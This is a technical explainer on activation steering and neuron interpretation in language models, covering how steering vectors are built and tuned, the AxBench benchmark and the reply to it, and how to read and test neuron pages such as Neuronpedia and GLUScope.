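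Averaging only removes differences that vary from pair to pair. If every formal text is also longer than its casual partner, the vector will partly represent length too. Multiple-choice data has a cruder version of this problem, since the two texts in a pair differ only in the answer letter. If "A" always stood for the wanted answer, the vector might push the model toward the letter A. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes the usual precaution, which is to randomise which letter stands for the wanted answer.

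For free text, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, had the model write both halves of 128 training pairs for each behaviour. They used one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to request the quality and another to request its opposite. They removed these prompts before recording the replies so that the vector would reflect the writing and not the request.

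Steering tends to work better when the individual differences point the same way, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, so they are worth comparing before averaging. In the toy example, the first two differences have a cosine of 0.82, which is encouraging. If the cosines were near zero, the average would capture little that the pairs have in common.

### Choosing the tokens and the layer

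The obvious token to record in a multiple-choice pair is the answer letter, but a paragraph of prose has no equivalent. Hundia and colleagues compared three options: averaging over every token of the reply, taking only the reply's last token, and taking the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing, with the system prompt left in. One of their tests was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. A judge model scored it, and they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Three models scored between 0.34 and 0.43 without steering. At the best layer, averaging raised all three to 0.89, and the last prompt token raised them to between 0.87 and 0.92. The reply's last token raised them less, to between 0.69 and 0.84, perhaps because that token is often punctuation.

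*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) distinguishes steering every token, including the prompt, from steering only the tokens the model generates, which doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. It also describes an alternative to the fixed push. The tool measures how far each token already lies along the vector and moves only those below a target value, raising them to that value, so a sentence that is already formal gets no extra push.

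The best layer is usually somewhere in the middle, but it differs between models. Raj looked for it by trying every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then testing nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the one that worked best. For seven behaviours, the best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28, they were 17 to 19.

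A search like this takes many runs, and someone (or a judge model) has to score the output of each. Hundia and colleagues found a shortcut that uses only the recordings from which the vector was made. Take the dot product of each recording with the vector to get its position along it. In the toy example the formal texts land at 1.84, 1.44 and 1.74, and the casual ones at −0.20, −0.36 and −0.42. The discriminability index d′ is the gap between the two averages, divided by the typical spread within a group:

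d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)).

Here it comes to about 12. Real data is messier, and in the study's multiple-choice tests the maximum values were roughly 5 to 10 for the behaviours that separated best and only 1.7 to 2.5 for the others.

Hundia and colleagues computed d′ at 22 layers and steered only at the three with the highest values, which took 15 steered runs instead of 110. In multiple-choice tests, this recovered a median of 97% of the improvement available at the best layer. In free writing, with vectors made from averaged reply tokens, the median was 100%. But the method sometimes failed. With vectors from the reply's last token, the three chosen layers raised Qwen3.5-9B's sycophancy score only to 0.52, while the best layer reached 0.84.

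Another shortcut is to read the residual stream at each layer as though it were the final one and check whether the correct token ranks first. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that doing this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted well which concepts could be steered in a model with 8 billion (a correlation of 0.85). But the method doesn't work for concepts like formality, which have no single correct token.

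### Weak pushes and strong ones

People who try steering for the first time often see no effect, double the strength a few times, and then get gibberish.

Suppose the model gives "therefore" a probability of 0.1% where it would normally write "so", and each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the log-odds of "therefore". The probability is then 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% at strengths 1 to 5. At strength 1 the word is seven times as likely as before, but it would still appear less than once in a hundred tries, so a handful of samples is too few to show the effect.

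Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived this S-shaped curve for a simplified model and found roughly the same shape in real ones. They also showed that as strength increases, the probability of most individual words rises, peaks and then falls. Words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a useful range of strengths where related words are still becoming more likely and the model still has plenty of words to choose from. At small strengths, the damage to the model's general ability to predict text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength does about four times as much damage.

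Very strong pushes fail because later layers rescale the stream before they use it. The toy token was at (−0.8, 2.0, −0.5), where the 2.0 carries the subject. At strength 0.5, the steered vector has a length of 2.1, and the subject makes up nearly all of it. The length grows to 4.6 at strength 5 and 49 at strength 50. Once a later layer has shrunk the vector of length 49 to standard size, almost nothing of the subject is left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength grows without limit, the output comes to depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. When they pushed models toward "joy" at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". When they pushed toward mathematics, the most likely words included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

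In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment and reading level of summaries in 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using vectors made from 100 pairs each. As the steering strength rose, the models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, and only later collapsed into repeating words associated with it. Steering sentiment led to much more invention than steering reading level, presumably because a positive summary of a negative article needs positive events to report. Larger models held up better at the same strengths. A summary with invented facts can still be fluent, so a fluency score alone won't detect the problem.

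### Plotting effect against fluency

The standard way to choose a strength is to try several and plot fluency against the effect. As the strength increases, the effect usually grows with little loss of fluency at first, and then fluency drops. A reasonable choice is the strength that has the largest effect while keeping fluency above a minimum set beforehand.

The fluency minimum matters because judges can mistake nonsense for successful steering. Hundia and colleagues accepted a setting only if at least 29 of 32 replies scored 1 or more for fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. For tasks with a right answer, accuracy is a better vertical axis. The graph is also the fair way to compare two vectors, since the same strength can be mild for one and severe for the other.

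For each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions, Raj searched for the strongest steering effect that lowered the score on each of three question-answering benchmarks by no more than a fixed number of percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Raj then tested the chosen setting once, unchanged, on new questions. Across the 109 distinct settings that involved any steering, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points in the selection data and by almost as much, 12.4 points, in the new data.

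The limits on damage were less reliable. With a limit of 1 point, the search selected no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the remaining 24 settings passed both tests on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Raj notes that small samples may explain part of the failure at 1 point. At the 3-point limit, steering also lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection, though only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear.

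Raj also ran the random and shuffled controls, plus a third control that used random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three had average effects near zero.

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, and steering free writing was harder. Positive steering for sycophancy raised a judge's score from 2.29 to 2.77 out of 4, and negative steering lowered it to 1.35. For the other two behaviours that Raj tested in free writing, the scores followed the direction of steering less consistently. Steering meant to change how a model writes should therefore be tested on free writing.

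### SAE features and trained vectors

Any feature direction from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as v, instead of one computed from contrastive pairs. For example, a user can search the feature labels for "baseball" and add the matching feature's direction to the stream. Many tools instead clamp the feature, setting its strength to a fixed value α regardless of the text. If the feature's current strength is f and its direction is d, clamping adds (α − f)·d to the stream, so the change is smaller at tokens where the feature is already strong.

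Steering with an SAE feature is convenient because someone else has already trained the SAE and the user needs no examples. But the feature may not do what its label suggests. In 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reported that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It also described "echo" features, which responded to much the same text. Strengthening one of them was normally enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required turning down several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes a hybrid method that again needs pairs of contrasting texts. The method runs the texts through the SAE, picks the features whose activations differ most between the two sides, and builds one vector from them.

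A third way to make a steering vector is to train it. The researcher collects replies that have the desired quality and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model, with the vector added, assigns those replies a high probability. This optimises for the effect directly, but each quality needs its own training run. A single neuron's output vector can also serve as a steering vector, and later sections describe how researchers have compared selected neurons with trained methods.

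### AxBench and the 2026 reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared these sources with each other and with the ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were machine-written labels of SAE features, so each one already had a matching SAE feature. The other methods got 144 examples per concept, half of them replies that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept.

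The steered model then answered 10 everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Half of the instructions were used to choose the strength, and the other half to test it. A judge model gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

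| Method | How it works | Mean score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetuning that learns a small edit to activations | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | Training all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Finetuning with small added weight matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A vector trained to detect and steer together | 0.543 |
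| Difference of means | The contrastive method | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | The direction of the labelled feature | 0.165 |
| Supervised steering vector | A vector trained only to steer | 0.026 |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and its lead was greater on the larger model. SAE features scored well below difference of means. Of the two trained vectors, one came close to finetuning and the other came last. Wu and colleagues found the last-place vector hard to use once its length was fixed at 1. Scores also depended on the layer. On the 9B model, difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

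Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were at least part of the SAE's problem. If a label misdescribed its feature, the SAE had to steer toward a concept using a feature that didn't represent it, while every other method learned from examples of the concept the label described. They also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in their examples, but the score didn't improve (0.157).

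Jørgensen and Hansen responded in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) with better labels for SAE features. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched each feature to users' tags on the posts, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On the AxBench scale, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark (around 0.6 on this model), but prompting still worked better.

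With an "alcohol" feature clamped on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then asked the user to drink responsibly (score 1.5). With an "ornithology" feature, it described Walt Disney as a plain, mousy bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge scored that answer 0 on whether it included the concept, which suggests that AxBench scores contain a fair amount of judging error.

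The two tests differed in more than the labels. Wu and colleagues sampled features from the whole list, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected those most likely to work. The tags were also simpler than the old labels, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features at layers 17 and 32, while AxBench added them at layers 20 and 31. Jørgensen and Hansen write that they tuned the strength for each feature and that AxBench used one value for all, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. The actual difference in tuning seems to be that Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 answers per strength instead of 10.

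The comparison with LoRA is the weakest part of the reply. Jørgensen and Hansen reran the prompting and SAE baselines, but took LoRA's score from the original paper, where it was tested on the older, harder concepts. If simpler tags helped prompting, they might well have helped LoRA and difference of means too. The reply therefore shows that SAE features with carefully checked labels can steer topics far better than AxBench suggested, but not, despite its title, that they beat the simple baselines on the same topics. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

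Steering can still be useful when prompting is an option. Braun and colleagues measured the sentiment of news summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A neutral prompt scored −0.08, a prompt asking for optimism raised the score to 0.27, and steering at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. In larger models the two methods were about equal. Using both worked best. With a matching prompt, steering Gemma 12B at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment as far as steering at 1.5 did alone. Because damage grows with strength, combining a prompt with weaker steering is probably the best practical way to control tone and topic at present.

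### Which features steer

It would help to know in advance which of several similar features will work. Three Anthropic researchers studied this problem in a short, preliminary note from May 2026 (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to mean "green" were active. The features fired on similar texts and directly promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

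The two features differed in what they feed into. Goel and colleagues ranked the later features that each one connects to, weighting every connection by how the features at its two ends are active together on real text. The inert feature led mainly to features for hex colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The effective one led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the inert feature would affect answers about hex codes, and it did. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the inert feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

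They then collected 10 groups of three to five lookalike features, with only one in each group that would steer a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activate each feature, the usual basis for labels, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, adding the downstream features instead improved it to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. Ten groups are very few, and 0.355 is still a poor score. The first score may be more useful, because it means that a label based on top examples is little help in predicting what a feature will do when someone steers with it.

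### What a successful steer proves

If adding a vector makes a model write formally, and adding shuffled or random vectors doesn't, then the vector can cause formal writing. Observing what a feature responds to doesn't provide this causal evidence. The result also shows that the model's later layers don't ignore the vector's direction.

Steering the model into formal writing doesn't show that it uses this direction when it writes formally without steering. Adding a large multiple of the vector can put the residual stream in a state that no ordinary text produces, and the later layers may react in ways they otherwise never would. The model might also have several mechanisms that produce formal text, only one of which the vector triggers.

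Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a simple argument for this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Suppose the later layers ignore the second entry of the toy stream. Then (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 5, 0.8) have exactly the same effect, although they point in very different directions, and we can't determine from the output which is the model's own "formality" direction. Real models probably have many directions that later layers nearly ignore. The argument treats the later layers as roughly linear, so it is most reliable for small pushes.

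Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment and two other traits, and found little change in the output. But random vectors generally do little, as Raj's controls showed. They also compared contrastive vectors with vectors from a different method. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but gave statistically similar results, which could mean either that both work or that both barely work.

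To find out whether the model normally uses a direction, a researcher has to take it away. They first check on ordinary text that the stream moves along the vector before formal passages. Then they remove that component and see whether the formality goes too. With v at length 1, the edit is

h' = h − (h · v)v.

The first formal text in the toy example, at (2.0, 1.1, 0.8), has a component of 1.84 along v, and removing it leaves about (0.90, 1.1, −0.67). If the same removal in a real model makes it write casually where it would have written formally, and leaves its other abilities intact, the direction helped produce the formal writing. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, as with any ablation.

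## What does a neuron's page show, and how should it be read?

At every token, the model adds some multiple of a neuron's output vector to the residual stream. The model therefore uses that vector's direction on its own, which may not be true of a steering vector's direction. A neuron's page shows evidence about which texts make the multiple large and what effect the addition then has.

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, though most of its later releases were SAEs and similar tools. It returned to neurons on 9 November 2026, when its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community. At one explanation per neuron, that would cover about 15% of them, and readers would have to interpret the remaining pages themselves.

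### How a tool computes the page

The tool runs a large collection of texts, called a corpus, through the model and reads every neuron's activation on every token. It can't keep them all. Some of Neuronpedia's existing pages for SAE features use 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public text collection, which makes 2.1 million tokens. For the 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, that would be nearly a trillion activations, or 1.9 terabytes at two bytes each. So the tool keeps a short list for each neuron and updates it as it goes:

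```
for each text in the corpus:
    run the model and read the neuron's activation on every token
    add to the counts of positive and negative activations
    if the text's highest activation beats the weakest one on the list:
        swap it in, with the surrounding words
    do the same for the text's most negative activation
```

GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze's viewer for gated neurons, keeps 16 examples per list and includes each text only once, so one document that repeats a phrase can't fill the list.

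The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny sample of its activations. GLUScope's corpus has just over 20 million tokens, so 16 examples amount to fewer than one per million tokens. Some tools therefore show weaker activations too. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger has examples from several ranges, such as the top 0.1% of activations and the bottom 50%. To build such a display, the tool estimates the boundaries of the ranges from a sample of activations, then picks texts at random within each range.

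Neuronpedia also gives an activation density, the share of tokens on which a unit fires. One SAE feature in Qwen3-8B has a density of 0.026%, or about 545 of the 2.1 million tokens. An SAE feature is exactly zero most of the time, so the tokens on which it fires are easy to count. A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so its density depends on the threshold the tool's author picked, and two sites can correctly give very different densities for the same neuron.

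The tool can compute the lists of promoted and suppressed words without a corpus. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token, and the tool can score tokens the same way using a neuron's output vector in place of the residual stream. Researchers call this vocabulary projection.

The neuron in the worked example had the output vector (0.5, −1, 0). If the vectors for " again", " never" and " table" are (0.6, −0.8, 0.1), (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4, −0.5), their dot products with the output vector are 1.1, −0.95 and 0. Ignoring the final rescaling, an activation of 1 raises the score of " again" by 1.1. But the activation in that example was −2.64, which lowers " again" by 2.9 and raises " never" by 2.5. Neuronpedia labels its two lists "positive logits" and "negative logits" (logits are the scores before the model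 converts them to probabilities). When the activation is negative, the neuron lowers the scores of the tokens under "positive logits" and raises those under "negative logits".

Neuronpedia's pages also have a box where users can type new text and see how the unit responds. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a Platform to Accelerate Research* calls this crucial for checking an interpretation, since the top examples can mislead.

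Anyone can make such pages at home, but processing the texts is slow. Gerstner and Schütze needed about five days on one data-centre graphics card to run their corpus through OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. After that, each page took 30 to 60 seconds. They publish the stored activations, so users can make pages for other neurons in that model without running the texts again.

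### Why gated neurons need four lists

A neuron's gate and up inputs can each be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations. GLUScope counts how often each combination occurs and keeps separate examples for each. Neuron 9,634 in OLMo's last layer shows why this separation is useful.

Gerstner and Schütze started from the neuron's weights. Its output vector closely matches the token " again", while its gate and up vectors both point the opposite way. On 67.7% of tokens in the corpus, the gate input was positive and the up input negative, so most activations were negative. This was surprising because gate and up vectors this similar would be expected to give inputs of the same sign nearly always, and therefore positive activations.

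In the examples where both inputs were positive, activations reached 3.48 but followed no obvious pattern. The strongest was on "door", followed by "often", and the second strongest was in "volcanoes", followed by "body". With a positive gate and a negative up input, activations reached −5.12, and the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The pattern was clearest when both inputs were negative, which was the case for 17% of tokens. The next word was then often "again", or "again" would have been plausible, as after "once". These activations never rose above 1.58, so a list of the largest positive activations would have omitted them all.

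These activations are small because SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28. Where "again" is likely, the residual stream already points toward it, so both dot products with "minus again" are negative. Two negative inputs give a small positive activation, so the neuron adds a little more "again" to the stream. An activation of 1.58 requires an up input of about −5.7, so a modest activation can come from a strong response to the text.

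The neuron's role on the other 83% of tokens is less clear. It may make "again" less likely where a different adverb belongs, which would fit the "meanwhile" and "instead" examples, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious connection. Ablating the neuron on those tokens would test this directly.

Neurons in models built differently can also have both positive and negative activations. For a small model that OpenAI trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, Lin and colleagues made a page that shows the strongest positive and negative activations side by side. One neuron's positive examples are the keyword `for`, and its negative ones are the function `sorted`. A tool that ranked activations by size and ignored their sign would mix the two, making the neuron look polysemantic even though the sign fully separates them.

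### Reading the output side

Every vector has ten highest-scoring words, so the scores matter as much as the words. On Neuronpedia's page for an SAE feature labelled as references to neurons in the brain, the top words are " neurons" at 3.47 and " neuron" at 3.05. The tenth, " dopamine", scores 1.50, and no suppressed word scores below −0.85. This feature clearly promotes a subject. On the page for the Qwen3-8B feature, the top ten scores run only from 0.26 to 0.22, for words that include " Household", " Workplace" and " Playground", and the most suppressed word scores −0.24. No word stands out, so any story built on those words would be misleading.

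The suppressed words deserve as much attention as the promoted ones. Another Neuronpedia page shows a feature in Qwen3-4B whose label mentions source code. Its promoted words have no clear theme and peak at 0.29, but its suppressed words, including " replacing", " occupy" and " assigned", reach −0.45 and share a theme that is missing from the label. Some of the entries look like gibberish only because the page prints Chinese tokens byte by byte. The first, "æĽ¿ä»£", is the Chinese word for "replace".

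Vocabulary projection skips every layer between the neuron and the output. This doesn't matter for OLMo's "again" neuron, which is in the last layer. But many later layers take the output of a neuron in the middle of the model as part of their input, and the neuron's main effect may come through them.

The J-lens tries to include those layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a simple question: if one nudges the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token t, how does the final stream move, at that token and at later ones? The answer is a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian. They compute it on 1,000 prompts and average:

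J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, tokens t, and all t′ from t onward.

To read a vector h, they replace all the later layers with this one matrix and then score the vocabulary as usual:

word scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h),

where W_U holds the token vectors and norm is the model's final rescaling. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later. To read a neuron, one can put its output vector in place of h, and then the reverse of that vector for the negative pole.

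Neuronpedia illustrates the lens by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and partway through, the lens shows "spiders" at the top of its list, though the word appears in neither the question nor a plain answer of "eight". A neuron that helped to supply the word could have top examples full of webs and legs, and someone who read only those examples might never guess that the neuron helped bring up the animal. By July 2026 the site offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

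The lens works poorly near both ends of a model. Gurnee and colleagues found its readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers the readings become the predicted next token. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The basic lens also outputs only single tokens, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several.

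Averaging can also hide a vector's effect. If a vector raises the score of "bank" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the lens shows no effect. More generally, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian needn't behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) finds that the words a lens gives also vary with the corpus of prompts used to fit it. A J-lens reading is best treated as a guess about what the neuron does in typical text.

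The words a feature promotes are also not enough on their own to interpret it. Goel and colleagues tested a group of three lookalike features on the colour of a sapphire. The promoted words suggest that all three are about blue, but the top examples of one, and the later features it feeds into, had nothing specifically to do with blue.

### How a page can mislead

The best-known warning about interpreting a neuron from its top examples is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). It looked at the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia question-answering set began with a date and described events, such as the Battle of Britain. Those from novels described people pulling things out of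 pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one of these datasets would have had a simple, confident interpretation that didn't fit the other two.

The team then showed two annotators sets of ten sentences from four corpora, without telling them which sets were top examples and which were random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and in 14% of the random sets. Across the corpora, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. But the annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, so a clear pattern didn't show that a unit was special.

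Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to two facts. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the furthest sentences in one corpus are about different things from the furthest in another.

But their units were entries of BERT's final output vector for a whole sentence, not neurons of an MLP layer, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. The result doesn't show that random directions are as good as MLP neurons. The advice to test an interpretation on several corpora applies to both.

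Top examples can also be hard to interpret when the corpus differs too much from the model's training data. For their page on OpenAI's Python model, Lin and colleagues first tried ordinary Python files. The top examples made no sense because the files' comments, names and strings contained words the model had never met in training. Simplified code made the examples easier to interpret. The team also had to write an explainer for Python, because a general-purpose one labelled everything "snippets of code".

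It is also easy to misread a neuron by looking only at the highlighted word. A language model's neuron often fires on one token and influences which token comes next. If a page highlights "once" and cuts the text off there, the neuron seems to be about "once", when it actually helps produce "again". GLUScope shows two tokens after the highlighted one, which is enough for "once again" but may not be enough for a neuron whose effect comes a sentence later.

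### Splitting a neuron into channels

Even a single pole can mix several meanings. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, which tries to separate these meanings using only the neuron's weights, without a corpus.

ROTATE relies on the shape of the word scores, which it measures by kurtosis. This is calculated by subtracting the mean from each score, dividing by the standard deviation, raising the result to the fourth power and averaging over all the scores. Kurtosis is 3 for scores that follow a bell curve, and 98 if 1% of tokens share one high score and the rest have zero. Avrahamy and colleagues checked the measure on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as each representing one concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

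Given a weight vector w, the method looks for a nearby vector v of the same length whose word scores z have high kurtosis. It minimises

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets the balance. The first term rewards a few words that stand out, and the rest keeps v from drifting too far from the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. The method then hides the words that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times, so that it doesn't keep finding the same channel.

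The evaluation covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For comparison, it used the features that best matched each neuron's weights from SAEs trained on the residual stream. A language model wrote a description of each channel or feature, then 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't. The description counted as faithful if the neuron responded significantly more to the fitting texts. The completeness test gave a judge model a text that activated the neuron and required it to pick the matching channel's description from five.

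| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, best SAE baseline | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, best SAE baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The chance score is 0.20 for completeness and came out between 0.17 and 0.25 for faithfulness. ROTATE scored higher in every comparison, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test, and the judge missed the right description about half the time. Avrahamy and colleagues also had to adapt the SAEs to a task they weren't trained for, because no existing method split up single neurons, so the table is weak evidence about SAEs in their usual role.

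Removing a channel from the neuron's gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched that channel and left it almost unchanged on others. This is partly because each text was assigned to the channel it aligned with most, but that assignment alone would not guarantee a drop to near zero. Removing a channel from the neuron's output vector cut the frequency of that channel's words by 87% to 90% when the model put the vector into words.

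ROTATE was most useful for texts below a neuron's strongest activations. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels into whole-neuron descriptions, one for each pole, and a judge model compared these with descriptions based on top examples. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions beat those of the strongest example-based method 63% to 69% of the time. On the very strongest texts, they roughly tied with a simpler method that combines top examples with vocabulary projection. Weights therefore seem to reveal more about a neuron's ordinary behaviour than top examples do, although top examples describe its extremes well.

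### A reading order for one neuron

1. Start with the counts. Find out how often each sign combination occurs and how large the activations get in each. If the page has only one list of examples, check whether it includes negative activations at all.

2. Look at the words for both poles before reading any examples, because they don't depend on which texts the page's corpus happened to contain. Use vocabulary projection in the last layers and the J-lens in the middle. In the first third of the model, neither is reliable, and the examples have to carry more of the weight.

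3. Read the examples for each sign combination separately, starting with the moderate ones. For each, write down the highlighted token and the few that follow. Starting at the top makes it tempting to explain away everything weaker.

4. Compare the two sides. If the examples suggest "once" and the output suggests "again", the neuron may be predicting a phrase. If they seem unrelated, try the J-lens, or ROTATE if one pole seems to mix several subjects.

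5. Write down a prediction that could fail. For the "again" neuron, it might be that both inputs are negative at the end of "She rang the bell, waited, and rang it once", but not at the end of "She rang the bell, waited, and left the".

6. Type in a dozen such sentences, including near misses, and then collect examples from a second corpus that is as different as possible. If the pattern changes with the corpus, the first interpretation was too narrow.

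7. Ablate the neuron on the texts where it should matter and measure the probability of the predicted word. A neuron can respond to a subject reliably and still make almost no difference to what the model writes.

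## What happens when every neuron is pushed on its own?

Ablation removes what a neuron normally adds. One can also force a neuron to add far more than usual and see what the model writes. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, has the results of doing this to every neuron in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all. The project pushed each neuron up, then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?"

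Without a push, the model introduces itself as Qwen, a large language model from Alibaba Cloud, and offers to help. When neuron 271 of layer 7 is pushed up, the model answers "I am a smallpox virus."

The site names no author, but *Who does Talkie say it is?*, a later project by Breen that uses the same method on another model, credits the site to Joshua Fonseca Rivera. Both projects cite single-neuron steering experiments by Sauers as their inspiration, but neither describes those experiments, so it is unclear how much of the method came from Sauers.

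### The size of the push

The tool applies the steering formula after the neuron's layer, with the neuron's output vector w as the steering vector:

h' = h + c·w, with c = ±α · r / ‖w‖.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector w, and r is the median length of the residual stream after that layer, taken over every prompt token except the first, whose vector is often far longer than the rest. The strength α is 1.25, 1, 0.75 or 0.5. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives every push in a layer the same length, α · r.

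Suppose the stream has a typical length of 40 and the neuron's output vector has length 0.5. At the top strength, c is 1.25 × 40 / 0.5 = 100, so the push has the same effect as raising the neuron's activation by 100. It adds a vector of length 50 to a stream of length 40. If the two are at right angles, the result has length √(40² + 50²), about 64. The rescaling in later layers then shrinks the original content to 40/64, or 62%, of its former size.

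| Strength α | Added activation c | Length of the push | Angle the stream turns | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100 | 50 | 51° | 62% |
| 1.0 | 80 | 40 | 45° | 71% |
| 0.75 | 60 | 30 | 37° | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 27° | 89% |

The last two columns don't depend on the invented lengths and are the same for any neuron whose output vector is at right angles to the stream. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) tested this geometry in six models. Before a push, the cosine between the stream and a neuron's output vector was typically about 0.00. After a push, the cosine matched the prediction to two decimal places.

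These pushes are very large. The weakest is 0.5 times the stream's length, compared with 0.2 in the earlier formality example. Liu also measured how hard a neuron can be pushed before the output breaks down into repetition, using 24 random neurons per model. The average breaking point in five Qwen and Llama models was between 1.37 and 1.65 times the stream's length. Qwen3-8B wasn't among them, but the smaller Qwen3-4B had the lowest average, 1.37.

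The site has begun to apply the same method to other models, but it won't suit all of them. Gemma-3-4B broke down at an average of 0.31 in Liu's test, so even the weakest of the four strengths would probably make it produce gibberish.

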